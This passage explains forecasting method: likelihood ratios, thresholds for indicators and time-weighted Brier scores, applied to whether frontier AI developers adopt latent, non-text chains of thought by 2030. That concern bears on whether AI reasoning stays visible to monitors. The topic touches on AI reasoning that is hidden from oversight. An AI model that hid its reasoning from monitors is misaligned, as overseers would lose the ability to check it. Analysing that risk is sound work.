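The next table shows the third step for the question about a latent chain of thought by the end of 2030. The forecaster starts at 25% and will check the indicators at the end of 2027. The percentages are again invented.

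| Indicator by the end of 2027 | Chance if adoption is coming | Chance if it is not | Multiply the odds if seen | If not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial depth: a developer confirms a model over four times as deep as GPT-4 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |
| No-text horizon: a model passes two hours on newly written questions | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Large-scale result: a latent chain of thought beats text in a model with 100 billion parameters | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.47 |
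| Commitments: the leading developers agree on a numerical limit on depth | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 1.29 |

Suppose only the no-text horizon passes its threshold. The combined ratio is 0.78 × 1.5 × 0.47 × 1.29 ≈ 0.71, so the probability falls from 25% to 19%. The missing large-scale result outweighs the longer horizon, even though news reports would probably present the longer horizon as a step towards hidden reasoning.

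Multiplying the ratios assumes that the indicators are independent once we know whether adoption is coming. They are not quite independent, because a deeper model will probably also do more without writing. If both indicators appear, the forecaster should use a smaller ratio for the second.

A threshold of four times GPT-4's depth is high enough that ordinary growth is unlikely to reach it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, so depth once doubled between generations without any looping. A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain measurements. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed this threshold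 in July, although Anthropic had judged that it had not. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the measured pace is consistent with either judgment. Requiring the lower end of the interval to pass the threshold would settle such cases but raise the alarm late. Requiring only the central estimate to pass would raise it earlier, but with more false alarms.

A developer can start using an architecture without using it heavily. Astra's reported loops count as first use of recurrent depth, but the degree is small. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) reports that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, like Greenblatt, worried that OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence later. To capture the difference, a forecaster could give a 25% chance that any frontier developer releases a latent chain of thought by the end of 2030, and a 30% chance that, if one does,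 most of its competitors have followed by then. The chance of wide use is then 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5%. If the first such model sells well, the 30% should rise sharply. If it proves hard to control and its developer withdraws it, the 30% should fall, even though the first-use question has already resolved to "yes".

For the last step, a forecaster whose estimate changed can average the Brier scores of the estimates, weighting each by how long it stood. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster holds 25% through 2027, then sees the large-scale result and holds 57% for the next three years. (This ignores the small drop that each year without a release should bring.) Another stays at 25% throughout.

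| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Forecaster who moved | Forecaster who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Release in the last month | (0.75² + 3 × 0.43²) ÷ 4 = 0.28 | 0.75² = 0.56 |
| No release | (0.25² + 3 × 0.57²) ÷ 4 = 0.26 | 0.25² = 0.06 |

Moving the estimate from 25% to 57% improves the score by 0.28 if the release happens and worsens it by 0.20 if it doesn't. The move improves the score on average if the true chance of release after the result was above 41%, the midpoint between the two estimates.

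Scoring can start before 2030 because the table of indicators also implies forecasts for the end of 2027. For example, the chance of the large-scale result is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 15% ≈ 26%. That forecast scores 0.07 if the result doesn't appear and 0.55 if it does. A forecaster who tracks a few dozen such indicators will learn within about a year whether their likelihood ratios are too strong or too weak, in time to correct the main estimate.
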